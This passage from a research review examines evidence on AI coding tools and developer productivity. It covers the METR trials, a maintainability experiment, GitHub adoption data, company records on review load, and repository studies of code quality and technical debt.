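Most of the correction happened before submission. After review, developers spent an average of 15 minutes on further changes if they had been allowed AI and 9 minutes if they had not. This difference could easily be due to chance, and six minutes would account for only a small part of a 19% slowdown on a two-hour task. The finished pull requests seemed equally good with and without AI. These developers knew how strict their reviewers were, and all of them said they submitted only high-quality work. Developers with lower standards might have finished sooner and left more for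 the reviewers to find.

Becker and colleagues considered 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers' optimism about the tool explains why they kept using it even though it slowed them down. Their familiarity with the code left less for the tool to add, and the slowdown was larger on tasks where they rated themselves expert or needed little reference material. The other three explanations are that the AI was unreliable, that it performed poorly on large and complex projects, and that it had no access to knowledge the developers had never written down. One developer described a line of code that had to stay because of an odd case of compatibility with older versions, which the model had no way to discover.

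The same people reported that AI saved them a lot of time on unfamiliar work. One, who was using a feature of the version-control system Git for the first time, thought the job would have taken three hours longer without AI.

The evidence was mixed or missing for nine explanations for the slowdown. Some developers said taking part had led them to overuse AI. Some may have used the extra time to do more. Developers wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when AI was allowed, but that difference wasn't statistically significant, and those who said their tasks had grown were slowed down less than the others. Others may have accepted slower work because it was easier. Several found working with AI less effortful, and 69% of the developers kept using Cursor after the trial, so they may have valued it for something other than speed.

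The evidence went against the remaining six explanations, which include cheating, an unfamiliar editor, outdated models and the choice of statistical method. Becker and colleagues call the whole analysis speculative, because 16 developers are too few to compare subgroups reliably.

The trial is good evidence that early-2025 tools could slow down experts who were sure the tools sped them up. It is much weaker evidence about developers in general, and Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from it. They think the same tools could well have sped up work substantially on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. They also expect more reliable models to change the result for similar developers.

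### The late-2025 trial and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025, as agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading. METR (2026) reports results for 57 developers and more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and METR recruited the other 47 from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. As in the first trial, developers described each task before METR decided at random whether they could use AI on it.

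| Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign in the table means that tasks took less time. METR's phrase "a speedup of -18%" is easy to misread as a slowdown. *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026), a practitioner's note, objects to posts that presented the result as proof of an 18% productivity boost. Those posts got the direction right but were too confident, because both late-2025 intervals include zero and METR itself considers the data unreliable.

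METR's main concern is that the trial missed the work that AI helps most. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One didn't submit tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 by hand, because the coin flip might have ruled out AI. Some also left tasks unfinished when they had to do them without AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks.

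A trial can miss most of the time AI saves if developers withhold some of their tasks. Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on half of a developer's tasks and 50% on the other half, and all the tasks take equally long without it. The true saving is 27.5%. If the developer submits only the first half, the trial will measure a saving of 5%, even if the researchers randomise those tasks properly.

A developer's refusal to work without AI shows only that they expect it to help. In the first trial, developers expected AI to save them time, but it slowed them down, so the 2-hour and 20-hour figures cannot be taken at face value. The important question is whether developers can at least tell which tasks will benefit more from AI than others.

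The blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found an overall speed-up of 6%. The speed-up was 12% on tasks where the developer had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD then roughly estimated a speed-up of 20% by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and would have been near the top of the observed range. TFD chose assumptions that favour large gains, set the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a bigger difference, and gave no uncertainty intervals, so the 20% mainly shows how much the missing data could matter.

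METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. Developers who ran an agent often did something else while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long the task had taken. If they counted the whole wait, the trial would understate the gain from AI. Some also told METR that their AI-assisted code differed in quality, or in how many tests and how much documentation they chose to write, which makes the times with and without AI harder to compare.

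METR concludes that AI probably sped up developers more in early 2026 than a year before, and that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the speed-up for the developers it studied. It seems right about the direction, because the returning developers' change from taking 19% more time with AI to 18% less is larger than chance would usually produce. However, the ten who came back may not be typical of the original sixteen, and the trial can't show how large the true speed-up was.

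### Trials of agents in 2026

Better tools have made this kind of trial harder to run, and there are still few randomised results on agents. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), an economics paper from May, describes every study it reviews as a test of code completion or chat. METR's trials are partial exceptions, because developers in the first used Cursor's agent or chat on most tasks where AI was allowed, and some in the second ran several agents at once. Stanford researchers registered *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (2026) in August, but it has no results yet.

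A small test at a robotics company gave less favourable results for agents. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), developers worked on six tasks under time limits. On the first of two test days, two developers attempted each task with an agent and two without. The agent did not make them faster. On two of the tasks, both developers with the agent ran out of time, while both without it finished early. The team lead also rated the agent-assisted solutions lower on average for functionality, code quality and readability. The developers complained most often about the agent's errors.

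Each comparison had only two people on each side, so one strong developer could have produced much of the difference. Robotics tasks, such as writing code that makes a machine stack objects in three dimensions, may also be harder than average for an agent. The result is a reason not to assume that agents help everywhere, but it is weak evidence about the average effect.

METR is considering several new designs, each with a drawback. Researchers could set the tasks themselves, which would stop developers from withholding tasks but would bring back the artificial tasks of the early trials. They could have each developer work either entirely with AI or entirely without it, but even more people might then refuse to take part, and the comparison would be less precise. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more developers to work without AI for a while, but they would cost more and leave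 little time for later faults to appear.

### The cost to the next developer

Borg and colleagues tested what happens when someone else has to change the code later, which none of the trials above measured. Their experiment ran in two phases between October 2024 and January 2025, with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers.

In the first phase, developers produced 76 solutions by adding a feature to a small Java recipe-search application. They wrote 39 with AI, mostly Copilot, ChatGPT or Cursor, and 37 without it. In the second phase, 75 other developers each received one of these solutions at random and had to extend it without AI. A difference in time between developers given AI-assisted code and the rest would therefore point to a difference in the code itself.

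Borg and colleagues measured how long the developers took, how they rated their own productivity, and test coverage (the share of lines of code that the tests run). They also used CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that falls when code contains patterns known to make it hard to follow. CodeHealth is a product of CodeScene, where Borg works.

| Second phase | Code written with AI | Code written without AI | Difference (95% interval) |
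|---|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | −37 minutes (−90 to +38) |
| Mean CodeHealth | 8.49 | 8.44 | +0.05 (−0.03 to +0.12) |
| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% | 0 points (−1 to +1) |
| Mean self-rated productivity, out of 5 | 3.95 | 4.06 | −0.1 (−0.4 to +0.1) |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The median time was shorter for developers who inherited AI-assisted code, whereas it should have been much longer if such code were usually a mess. A separate analysis, which adjusted for the first developer's skill and experience with AI, found CodeHealth only 0.1 points higher where that person was a habitual AI user.

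In the first phase, the median time was 30.7% shorter with AI. Together, the two results suggest that the first developer's time savings did not make the code harder for the second developer to extend. The first result is weaker because Borg and colleagues gave AI to people who already liked using it instead of assigning it at random. That choice also affects the second phase, because the AI users included more Java beginners and fewer advanced Java developers, which should, if anything, have made their code harder to extend.

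The trial is stronger evidence against a very large penalty than against a moderate one. Borg and colleagues wanted at least 128 people in the second phase, for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. With 75, the chance was about 57%, and only 17% for a small effect. The interval for the time includes a penalty of up to 38 minutes, or 22% of the median time without AI. Nearly half of all participants took breaks, so many of the times are their own estimates. Taking breaks also had a much larger effect on the recorded time than the origin of the code did.

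Even a small slowdown in later changes matters because developers change the same code many times. If AI saves 3 hours on a 10-hour feature but makes every later change 5% slower, a change that would otherwise take 3 hours takes 9 minutes longer, and the saving is gone after 20 such changes. A trial with one change per solution could not have detected a slowdown of that size.

Among the developers who extended AI-assisted solutions, 55% made already complex code more complex, compared with 31% of the others. But they also removed such complexity more often (20% against 9%), and they were less likely to introduce a different fault, the overuse of basic data types. The amount of code is also a concern. Four AI users in the first phase added more than 2,000 lines each, while nobody without AI added more than 660. The longest solution, at nearly 10,800 lines, had the second-highest CodeHealth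 score of the first phase. Most of it consisted of comments, tests and a third-party styling library, but someone would still have to maintain all of it.

Borg and colleagues also gave developers in the second phase only solutions that had passed the task's automatic acceptance tests. An abandoned draft could waste much of the first developer's time, or a fault that the tests missed could cause serious problems later, without affecting the second phase. The developers also didn't return to their own code months later to see whether they still understood it. The application started with only about 2,500 lines, far fewer than the projects in METR's first trial, where unwritten knowledge of the code mattered so much.

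Many developers now give a whole task to an autonomous agent, but nobody in the first phase did. The second phase banned AI, which made it a fair test of how readable the code was for people, but in 2026 the next developer would probably use an agent. An agent may get through long, repetitive code that would tire a person, or it may copy a bad design into every new feature, and the trial can't show which is more common.

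## Company and repository records of output

None of these trials measured how much finished software the developers released. Records of ordinary work can show this, because GitHub and company systems log commits, pull requests and releases over many years and for far more people than researchers could recruit into a trial. But the developers in these records chose when and how much to use AI, so researchers have to estimate what they would have produced without it.

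### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They used Copilot subscriptions that began in 2022 to identify people who adopted autocomplete. To identify people who adopted agents in 2025, they used Microsoft's records of Copilot use and traces in public projects, such as the instruction file that Claude Code reads when it starts. They paired each adopter with a developer who never adopted any of the tools. The paired developer had made a pull request on the same date or in the same week one year earlier, and had made a similar number of commits in the preceding 11 weeks. They then compared how much each person's output changed from its earlier average.

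Activity jumps while people try out a new tool. In their first week with an agent, adopters made an estimated 259% more commits than they would have without it. The main estimates therefore cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption.

| Change in weekly output | Autocomplete | Agents working beside the developer | Agents working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
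| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured |

The headline figures of 180% more commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases are the rounded sums of these rows. They combine different groups of people, since nobody tracked the same developers from autocomplete in 2022 to agents in 2025. The 30% excludes any effect of agents working alone, because Demirer and colleagues could not isolate that effect on releases. Without those agents, the rise in commits is about 145%, still nearly five times the rise in releases.

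The figures are averages of percentages, which give a hobbyist who makes one commit a week as much weight as a professional who makes a hundred. If the hobbyist goes from 1 to 2 and the professional from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but together they make 11% more commits. The least active developers gained most. With agents working beside them, the least active quarter made 217% more commits and the most active quarter 62% more. The tenth of developers with the most commits made only 12% more, and the tenth with the most releases published no more than before. Adopters' total output therefore probably grew by much less than 180%.

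Releases are the closest of these measures to finished software, but the estimate for them is the least secure. A percentage change cannot be calculated from zero, so Demirer and colleagues had to leave out anyone who had published no release in the weeks before adoption, which left only 2,800 of about 17,300 Claude Code adopters. The 30% estimate could be too low, because it excludes developers who published a first release thanks to an agent and because a release may now contain more new features than it used to.

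### How well the comparison holds up

Adopters and their matches had similar trends before adoption, which supports the comparison. The autocomplete result is roughly in line with the randomised evidence. Demirer and colleagues compare their 36% rise in commits with the 26% rise in pull requests that Cui and colleagues found. Their estimate for pull requests is lower, at 11%, but still within the earlier study's wide interval.

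People may adopt a tool just as they begin a busy period, and pairing them with someone active on the same date may not fully correct for this. To see how large the problem might be, Demirer and colleagues repeated the analysis for two products without AI: GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, and Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. Commits rose by 23% after people adopted Docker and by 14% after they adopted GitHub Pro, though the 14% rise could be due to chance. Even if the whole Docker effect came from busy periods, agents working beside the developer would still have raised commits by about 86%.

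The check is less reassuring for releases, which rose by 12% after people adopted Docker, compared with 10% for autocomplete and 20% for agents. Lines of code rose by 183% with Docker, compared with 228% with autocomplete. Docker may make developers more productive, so these figures do not measure bias alone. But the increase with Docker is also much smaller for releases than for lines of code, so some of the same gap with AI may reflect how these measures behave when people adopt any new tool.

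Public records also miss many users. In November 2025, only 24% of the people who used Copilot's autonomous agent had left a public record of using it. The rest had used it only in private projects, where companies keep most of their code.

Among people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch, the gain in commits shrank and levelled off for some months, then grew sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The gain from autocomplete did not grow in 2022, when the model behind it stayed the same. Demirer and colleagues infer that the later growth came more from better models than from practice. Their activity data end in March 2026, so the estimates may be too low for current agents.

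### Estimating the bottleneck

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with the bottleneck model described earlier. They estimated it from autocomplete alone, because autocomplete directly speeds up only the writing of code. If output at one stage grows by a factor G and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage grows by

(θG^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

σ is the elasticity, as before, and θ is how strongly a stage's output responds to the output of the stage before it. They started with the measured growth in lines of code, a factor of 3.28, and applied the formula once for each of the five later stages. They then chose the values of σ and θ that best fit the measured gains, about 0.25 for σ and 0.75 for θ.

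| Gain with autocomplete | Files | Commits | Pull requests | Projects | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 51% | 36% | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Fitted model | 54% | 30% | 19% | 13% | 9% |

In the fitted model, the code that autocomplete added raises releases by 9.1%, and even unlimited code would raise them by only 9.4%. Agents raised releases by 20%, more than the model predicts for any amount of code. One would expect this if agents also help with later stages, for instance by summarising changes for a reviewer. The bottleneck can therefore ease as tools take on more of the process.

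The elasticity is a rough estimate. It comes from fitting two unknowns to five measured gains, some of them imprecise, and it assumes that every stage works the same way. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised and treat the result as suggestive.

Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that Demirer suggests firms make development teams smaller and move resources to merging, releasing and maintaining software. This advice does not depend on the exact number.

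### More apps, but no more use

Because a release is worth little if nobody uses it, Demirer and colleagues counted new products in four software marketplaces. Apple's App Store gained between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month before agents spread, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in mid-2026. On Google Play, new apps fell over a long period to about 42,000 a month in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, had no comparable increase.

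Demirer and colleagues found that total early use of new products was flat or falling in the three stores where supply was growing or recovering. They measured this use by adding up the downloads, or for Apple the number of ratings, that each month's new products received in their first three months. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

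One explanation is that many of the extra apps are poor. AI makes it easy to produce an app that can be published, but the developer still has to test it, polish it and adapt it to what people want. Developers may also take on unpromising projects because code now takes less work to write. The other explanation is that good apps are going unnoticed. Search rankings, recommendations and people's attention don't expand when the number of apps doubles, and a new app may need more than three months to attract users. Demirer and colleagues say they cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data. Apps from 2025 should gain users later if slow discovery is the cause, but not if the apps are poor.

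Later figures show the same pattern. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimates that about 600,000 new apps were released in 2025 and 560,000 in the first half of 2026 alone (Sellers, 2026, *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%*). Downloads rose by only 2% in that half-year (Mendes, 2026, *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026*). This does not settle the matter either, because people have limited time for apps, and a good new one may replace an old one.

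Demirer and colleagues go further and rule out that the extra apps gave people software better suited to their tastes, because a growing share found almost no audience. That conclusion seems too strong. If monthly releases double from 40,000 to 80,000 while the share with at least ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number of apps with at least ten ratings still rises from 8,400 to 11,200. Some people also build apps mainly for themselves, and any benefit they get doesn't show up in the ratings. The marketplaces also exclude software that companies write for internal use.

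### A company that ordered twice the output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the private records of a company that sells software to other businesses and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company paid for assistants, first mainly the code editor Cursor and then Claude Code, and did not limit how much anyone could spend.

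The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. The 246 developers active in both periods increased their output slightly more, by a factor of 2.15, so new recruits do not explain the increase.

To estimate how much of the rise came from AI, He and colleagues analysed the 564 developers with at least three active months. They used a difference-in-differences method, comparing developers whose AI use changed with colleagues whose use did not change at the same time. A simple comparison of AI users with non-users would have been misleading, because early adopters were already far more productive before they adopted AI.

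The main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by a factor of 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use. About 12% came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest was linked to how much AI-written code the developer had accumulated. The order itself coincided with little change.

The remaining growth, a factor of about 1.43, occurred among both AI users and non-users, mostly in early 2026. AI may have caused some of it, for example through automated reviewers that sped up everyone's work. He and colleagues therefore estimate that AI multiplied the company's output by about 1.5 to 2.09.

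Even the lower figure is uncertain. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, give average gains of 14% and 18%, and neither is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. By 2026 the methods also had few non-users left for comparison, whose output was rising too. The evidence that AI raised output is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular size of gain.

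### Heavy users, old code and the bill

The top quarter of developers by AI use roughly tripled their output. Average users gained between 5% and 26%, and light users gained nothing. This doesn't show that a light user would triple their output by using AI more, because a developer with a lot of code to write will both use the assistant more and submit more pull requests. Comparing developers by how much AI-written code they have accumulated has the same problem, because anyone who ships more also accumulates more of it.

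The gains were similar at most levels of seniority but varied with the age of the code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the estimate was not statistically significant. The older code included a large core that the company had begun in 2012. METR's first trial, in which AI slowed developers down, also involved large, long-established projects. But the company's newer repositories also use more modern technology, so age may not be the cause.

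He et al. found no clear extra gain for AI users after three major model releases, whereas Demirer et al. linked one such release to a jump in output. The two results are compatible, because He et al. could have missed a gain. After the last release, only 36 developers at the company had any month without recorded AI use, too few for a precise comparison. Any improvement that helped the whole company at once would also have counted as part of the general trend.

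Spending on Claude Code grew much faster than output. The average bill per developer rose from $42 in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, a factor of about 20, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.7. The April bill was roughly $19 per pull request. If AI raised output by a factor of 1.46, about 14 of each developer's 44 pull requests were extra, and each extra one cost about $60. This is little compared with an engineer's pay, but it excludes other AI tools and everyone's time, including the reviewers'.

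### What the extra pull requests contained

He et al. found no sign that developers were splitting their work into smaller pull requests to meet a target. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. Developers were active on about one more day a month, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%.

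He and colleagues also sorted pull requests by their titles and branch names, then estimated how much each type had grown with AI at April 2026 levels of use. Bug fixes grew by a factor of 2.6, new features by 2.1 and maintenance, such as tests, documentation and updates to outside code, by 1.9. The extra work was therefore not mainly upkeep, which counts against the idea that the assistants did only chores. However, a new feature can also be routine, and the type of a pull request does not show whether the developer or the assistant made the difficult decisions. A third of the pull requests fitted none of the types, and AI tends to write titles that are easier to classify, which may exaggerate the growth in features and fixes.

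The growth in bug fixes could mean that developers were repairing old faults or faults in new AI-written code. In early 2025 the average developer opened about 50 fixes for every 100 features. The estimated growth rates imply about 62 fixes per 100 features at April 2026 levels of use. If the additional fixes are repairs to AI-written code, the company counted rework as output.

He and colleagues looked for such repairs. In the week after a pull request was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository if the company had labelled the pull request as AI-written. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, which suggests that the extra fixes reflect a busy developer more than faulty code. The test would miss fixes by colleagues and faults noticed after the first week. The cause of the extra fixes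 remains unknown without records of which lines each fix changed or which reported fault it addressed.

### Who checked the code

Pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so pull requests per reviewer doubled. The company handled the increase mainly by automating review. The share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from 19% to 84%, while the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%.

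These percentages understate the growth in pull requests without human review because the total number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, about 11 had no human review. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025, and about 99 of the 310 had no human review, roughly nine times as many.

Human review also seems to have become less thorough. The share of pull requests that a reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%, while the share that received only a silent approval stayed at about half. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but silently approved about twice as many as before. The records can't show whether reviewers read pull requests carefully before silently approving them.

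When people reviewed AI-written pull requests, the time from first human review to final decision was about 20% longer than for other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. The AI-written ones drew about 9% more comments but no more rounds of revision. Among changes that received written human comments, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from first commit to merge in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. The company's overall times improved because more changes bypassed this kind of review.

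Even so, the share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes stayed roughly flat, declining slightly. Reverts would probably have risen if weaker review had let through many obvious faults, so this is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It is much weaker evidence that quality stayed the same, because a team reverts a change only after someone notices a problem and decides that undoing the change is the best fix.

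Suppose 10 of every 100 changes contain a fault. At first, reviewers catch eight, which are corrected, and the team soon notices and reverts the other two. Later, reviewers catch only four, so six get through. If fewer people now know the code and the team notices and reverts only two of the six, the revert rate is still 2%, but four faults remain in the product.

Teams can also repair a faulty change with another pull request instead of undoing it, and an agent makes such repairs easy. At April 2026 levels of use, the estimated growth was 2.6 times for bug fixes and 1.4 times for reverts. He and colleagues also found that AI-labelled pull requests were less likely than others to be reverts, but the label shows whether AI wrote the revert, not whether it wrote the code that failed. They had no records of outages, security problems or how hard the code had become to change. Those records would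 be a much better test of the new review process.

### Weeks with and without Copilot

Comparing different people can mislead when the keenest AI users are also the most productive, so *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) compares each of 16,223 Microsoft engineers with themselves in different weeks. The data cover 43 weeks from February to December 2025. The researchers counted each engineer's weekly interactions with Copilot (suggestions, prompts and accepted suggestions) and adjusted for time spent in code editors and web browsers.

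| Copilot interactions in the week | Pull requests compared with weeks of no use |
|---|---|
| 1–41 | +21% |
| 42–164 | +39% |
| 165 or more | +41% |

Because these figures are adjusted for time, they measure output for a given amount of work. They leave out any benefit from Copilot letting engineers finish sooner and do something else, so the full benefit could be larger.

Heilman and colleagues tested several other explanations. If engineers were simply more energetic in weeks when they used AI, the number of pull requests should also have risen when they used Copilot in Word or Outlook, but it hardly changed. If a team deadline had caused both the AI use and the extra output, an engineer's colleagues should have produced much more in the same weeks, but they produced only 1–2% more. Engineers also reviewed more of their colleagues' code in heavy-use weeks, so they had not just switched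 from reviewing to writing. The gain was largest, at 70%, for pull requests that touched seven or more files, so engineers had not split their work into smaller pieces either.

The checks cannot rule out that engineers had easier or more suitable work in the weeks when they used Copilot heavily. Suppose an engineer spends one week building a well-understood feature and the next tracking down an obscure fault, with equal hours in the code editor. The first week involves more typing, which produces more Copilot suggestions, and also more pull requests. Copilot use and output would rise together even if Copilot had no effect. Heilman and colleagues acknowledge that easier tasks or bursts of motivation could explain the result. All three work for Microsoft, which owns Copilot. They did not measure code quality or later corrections.

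Individual Microsoft engineers produced hardly more in their weeks of heavy use than in their weeks of moderate use, whereas heavy users at the company in the previous study gained far more than average users. Heavy use may help more with Claude Code than it did with Copilot, but who the heavy users were and what they worked on probably explain part of the difference.

### What self-selection leaves uncertain

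Each study controls for one kind of selection but leaves another. Demirer and colleagues matched adopters with developers who had been equally active, but someone who installs an agent may be about to start an ambitious project when the matched developer is not. The study by He and colleagues controlled for lasting differences between developers, but people may have adopted AI in the same month that they resolved to produce more. Heilman and colleagues compared engineers with themselves, but the engineers chose when to use Copilot, and their tasks changed from week to week.

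Selection can also make the gain look smaller. At the company with the target, He and colleagues counted 113 developers as never adopting AI, but 36 of them had submitted at least one AI-labelled pull request. When the researchers reclassified them as adopters and corrected other adoption dates, the average estimated gain rose from 42% to 51%.

Random assignment would solve these problems but is now difficult to arrange. Heilman and colleagues point out that if Microsoft took Copilot away from randomly chosen engineers, many would switch to another assistant, and the company would learn only how disruptive it is to lose a familiar tool. Researchers could still randomly offer training, larger budgets or early access to a new agent, which would measure the effect of the extra help but not of AI as a whole.

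Even an accurate estimate of the gains for developers who chose AI might not apply to those who did not. Developers tend to adopt a tool when they expect it to suit their work, so an employer who makes everyone use it may see smaller gains among those who hadn't chosen it. A team that mostly maintains old code has particular reason for caution, since the gain on that kind of work was small and uncertain at the company with the target.

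## Repository studies of review, correction and technical debt

The records of the company with the doubling target did not link fixes to the lines they repaired. Researchers can make that link in public repositories, and have used them to estimate how much correction AI-written code needs. They have also studied whether the code adds to technical debt, meaning shortcuts and tangled code that work today but slow down later changes.

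Nothing in a repository measures rework directly. Each of the usual measures can also move for reasons unrelated to the quality of AI-written code.

| Measure | What a rise may mean | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Review rounds | Reviewers keep finding faults | Larger changes, stricter reviewers, or an agent that responds so fast that asking again costs little |
| Rejected pull requests | Poor code | Duplicate or unwanted proposals, or experiments that nobody meant to merge |
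| Churn | Developers had to redo the code | New features, reformatting, or tools that regenerate whole files |
| Follow-up fixes | Reviewers missed faults | More users reporting faults, or developers labelling more changes as fixes |
| Duplicated code | Copying instead of reuse | Repetitive tests or generated files |
| Complexity and warnings | Code that is hard to maintain | A growing project, or false alarms |

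Rejection rates can differ greatly between agents that write equally good code, depending on which drafts become pull requests. Several of the studies below use *AIDev*, a public collection of agents' pull requests introduced in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025). *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) used part of it to compare five agents with people. Its counts imply that projects merged 83% of Codex's pull requests, 76% of people's, 54% of those from the autonomous agent Devin and 43% of Copilot's. But suppose two agents write equally good code, and developers discard one agent's bad drafts before opening a pull request, while the other agent opens one for every attempt. The first agent will have far fewer rejections.

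### Projects before and after adopting AI

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compares 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 matched projects that never did. The matched projects had the same main programming language and had developed similarly over the previous six months. The study dates adoption from the first appearance of a file of standing instructions for Cursor, which some teams save with their project. It uses a difference-in-differences analysis of monthly data up to August 2025. Most of the adopting projects were small, with a median of three contributors.

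Some of the same researchers repeated the analysis for coding agents. In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) started from *AIDev*, used data up to November 2025, and treated a project's first agent-written pull request as the date it adopted an agent. They separated 401 projects with no trace of an AI code editor from 117 that had used one before adopting an agent.

Both studies measured quality with SonarQube, which scans code without running it. It flags likely bugs, security holes and awkward constructions, and scores how hard the code is to follow. Brackets in the table mark changes that are not statistically significant.

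| Average change after adoption | Cursor | Agent, no AI editor | Agent after an AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | (+3%) | +36% | (+3%) |
| Lines added | +29% | +77% | (−6%) |
| Share of duplicated lines | (+7%) | (+8%) | (−1%) |
| Warnings | +30% | +18% | (+19%) |
| Complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |

The effects changed over time, which the averages don't show. In the first month with Cursor, projects added three to five times as many lines as expected and made 55% more commits. In the second month, they still made 14.5% more commits. After that, the gain in speed disappeared, but the extra warnings and complexity remained.

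Agents gave a longer boost to projects that had not used an AI editor. These projects added about three times as many lines as expected in the month of adoption, and 49% to 109% more than expected over the following six months. Complexity rose by 21% at first and by about 49% after five months. Projects that had already used an AI editor made 16% to 28% more commits for about three months. By the sixth month, they made about 35% fewer commits and added 61% fewer lines than expected.

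The results for this last group are the weakest, because Agarwal and colleagues found only 73 comparison projects for it. Complexity was also higher than expected two months before the first agent-written pull request. The agent can't have caused that unless developers were using it before it left a trace, so these projects probably differed from the comparison projects in some other way.

Most of the increase in warnings after projects adopted Cursor came with the growth of their code. When He and colleagues modelled how size, speed and quality affect each other from month to month, Cursor had no separate effect on warnings. This suggests that a team writing as much code by hand would have had about as many. Cursor still raised complexity by about 9% compared with projects growing in the same way, which suggests that the AI-written code was somewhat harder to follow.

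Technical debt explains only part of why the speed gain faded. According to the same model, the measured 42% rise in complexity would reduce the lines added in the next month by about 22%. (The paper's text gives this reduction as 64.5% for a doubling of complexity, but its own coefficient implies 39%.) Complexity would have to more than quadruple to cancel the boost from Cursor. He and colleagues think many developers tried the tool, became frustrated and stopped using it. Projects remained faster than expected in months when developers were still editing Cursor's instruction file, but people are also more likely to edit that file when they are already working hard on the project.

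*A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) points out that two projects new to AI may also differ in whether they give their agents written rules, and links such rules to a smaller loss of quality. If the rules cause this difference, some of the quality loss in these averages is avoidable.

### Whether experts inherit the maintenance

Project averages can't show who does the extra work. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, looked for a shift in work after GitHub released a restricted preview of Copilot in June 2021. They compared 1,660 Microsoft-owned open-source projects in the five languages the preview officially supported, including Python and JavaScript, with 1,095 in other languages, such as Java and C#, over the year before and the year after the release. Microsoft employees were probably among the main early users,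 but the researchers couldn't see who used Copilot.

Projects in the supported languages gained 18% more lines of code and 4% more pull requests. Xu and colleagues measured rework by counting the commits that developers added to a pull request after submitting it. That count rose by 2.4% for a given number of pull requests.

The changes were larger among individual contributors. The quarter of contributors with the most commits before the preview made 19% fewer commits afterwards and reviewed 6.5% more pull requests. The least active quarter made 43.5% more commits and opened 17.7% more pull requests. Xu and colleagues conclude that Copilot helped peripheral contributors write more code, which experienced developers then had to check.

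That may be right, but the extra reviewing is too small to account for the fall in commits. Xu and colleagues estimate that each core developer reviewed about 10 more pull requests a year and made 164 fewer commits. Ten reviews would rarely take as long as the work behind 164 commits. In the model that compares core developers with the rest, the difference in reviewing is significant only at the 10% level.

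Sorting people by past activity can create the same pattern even if AI has no effect. Someone who was unusually busy one year will probably do less the next, and someone who was unusually quiet will probably do more. Removing this tendency from the estimate requires comparing the busiest developers in supported languages with the busiest in other languages. The equation for the main individual result has no term for how the busiest developers' output changed in general, so the estimate may partly reflect this tendency.

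### How long agent-written code lasts

Later studies tracked code after it was merged, with conflicting results. Popescu and colleagues found that, over periods of up to three weeks, human commits kept all their new lines more often than any agent's commits did. Kraishan followed merged changes for 90 days and found that no agent's code needed more follow-up commits per line than human code. *Will It Survive?* (2026) found that agent-written lines lasted longer than human-written ones in the same projects.

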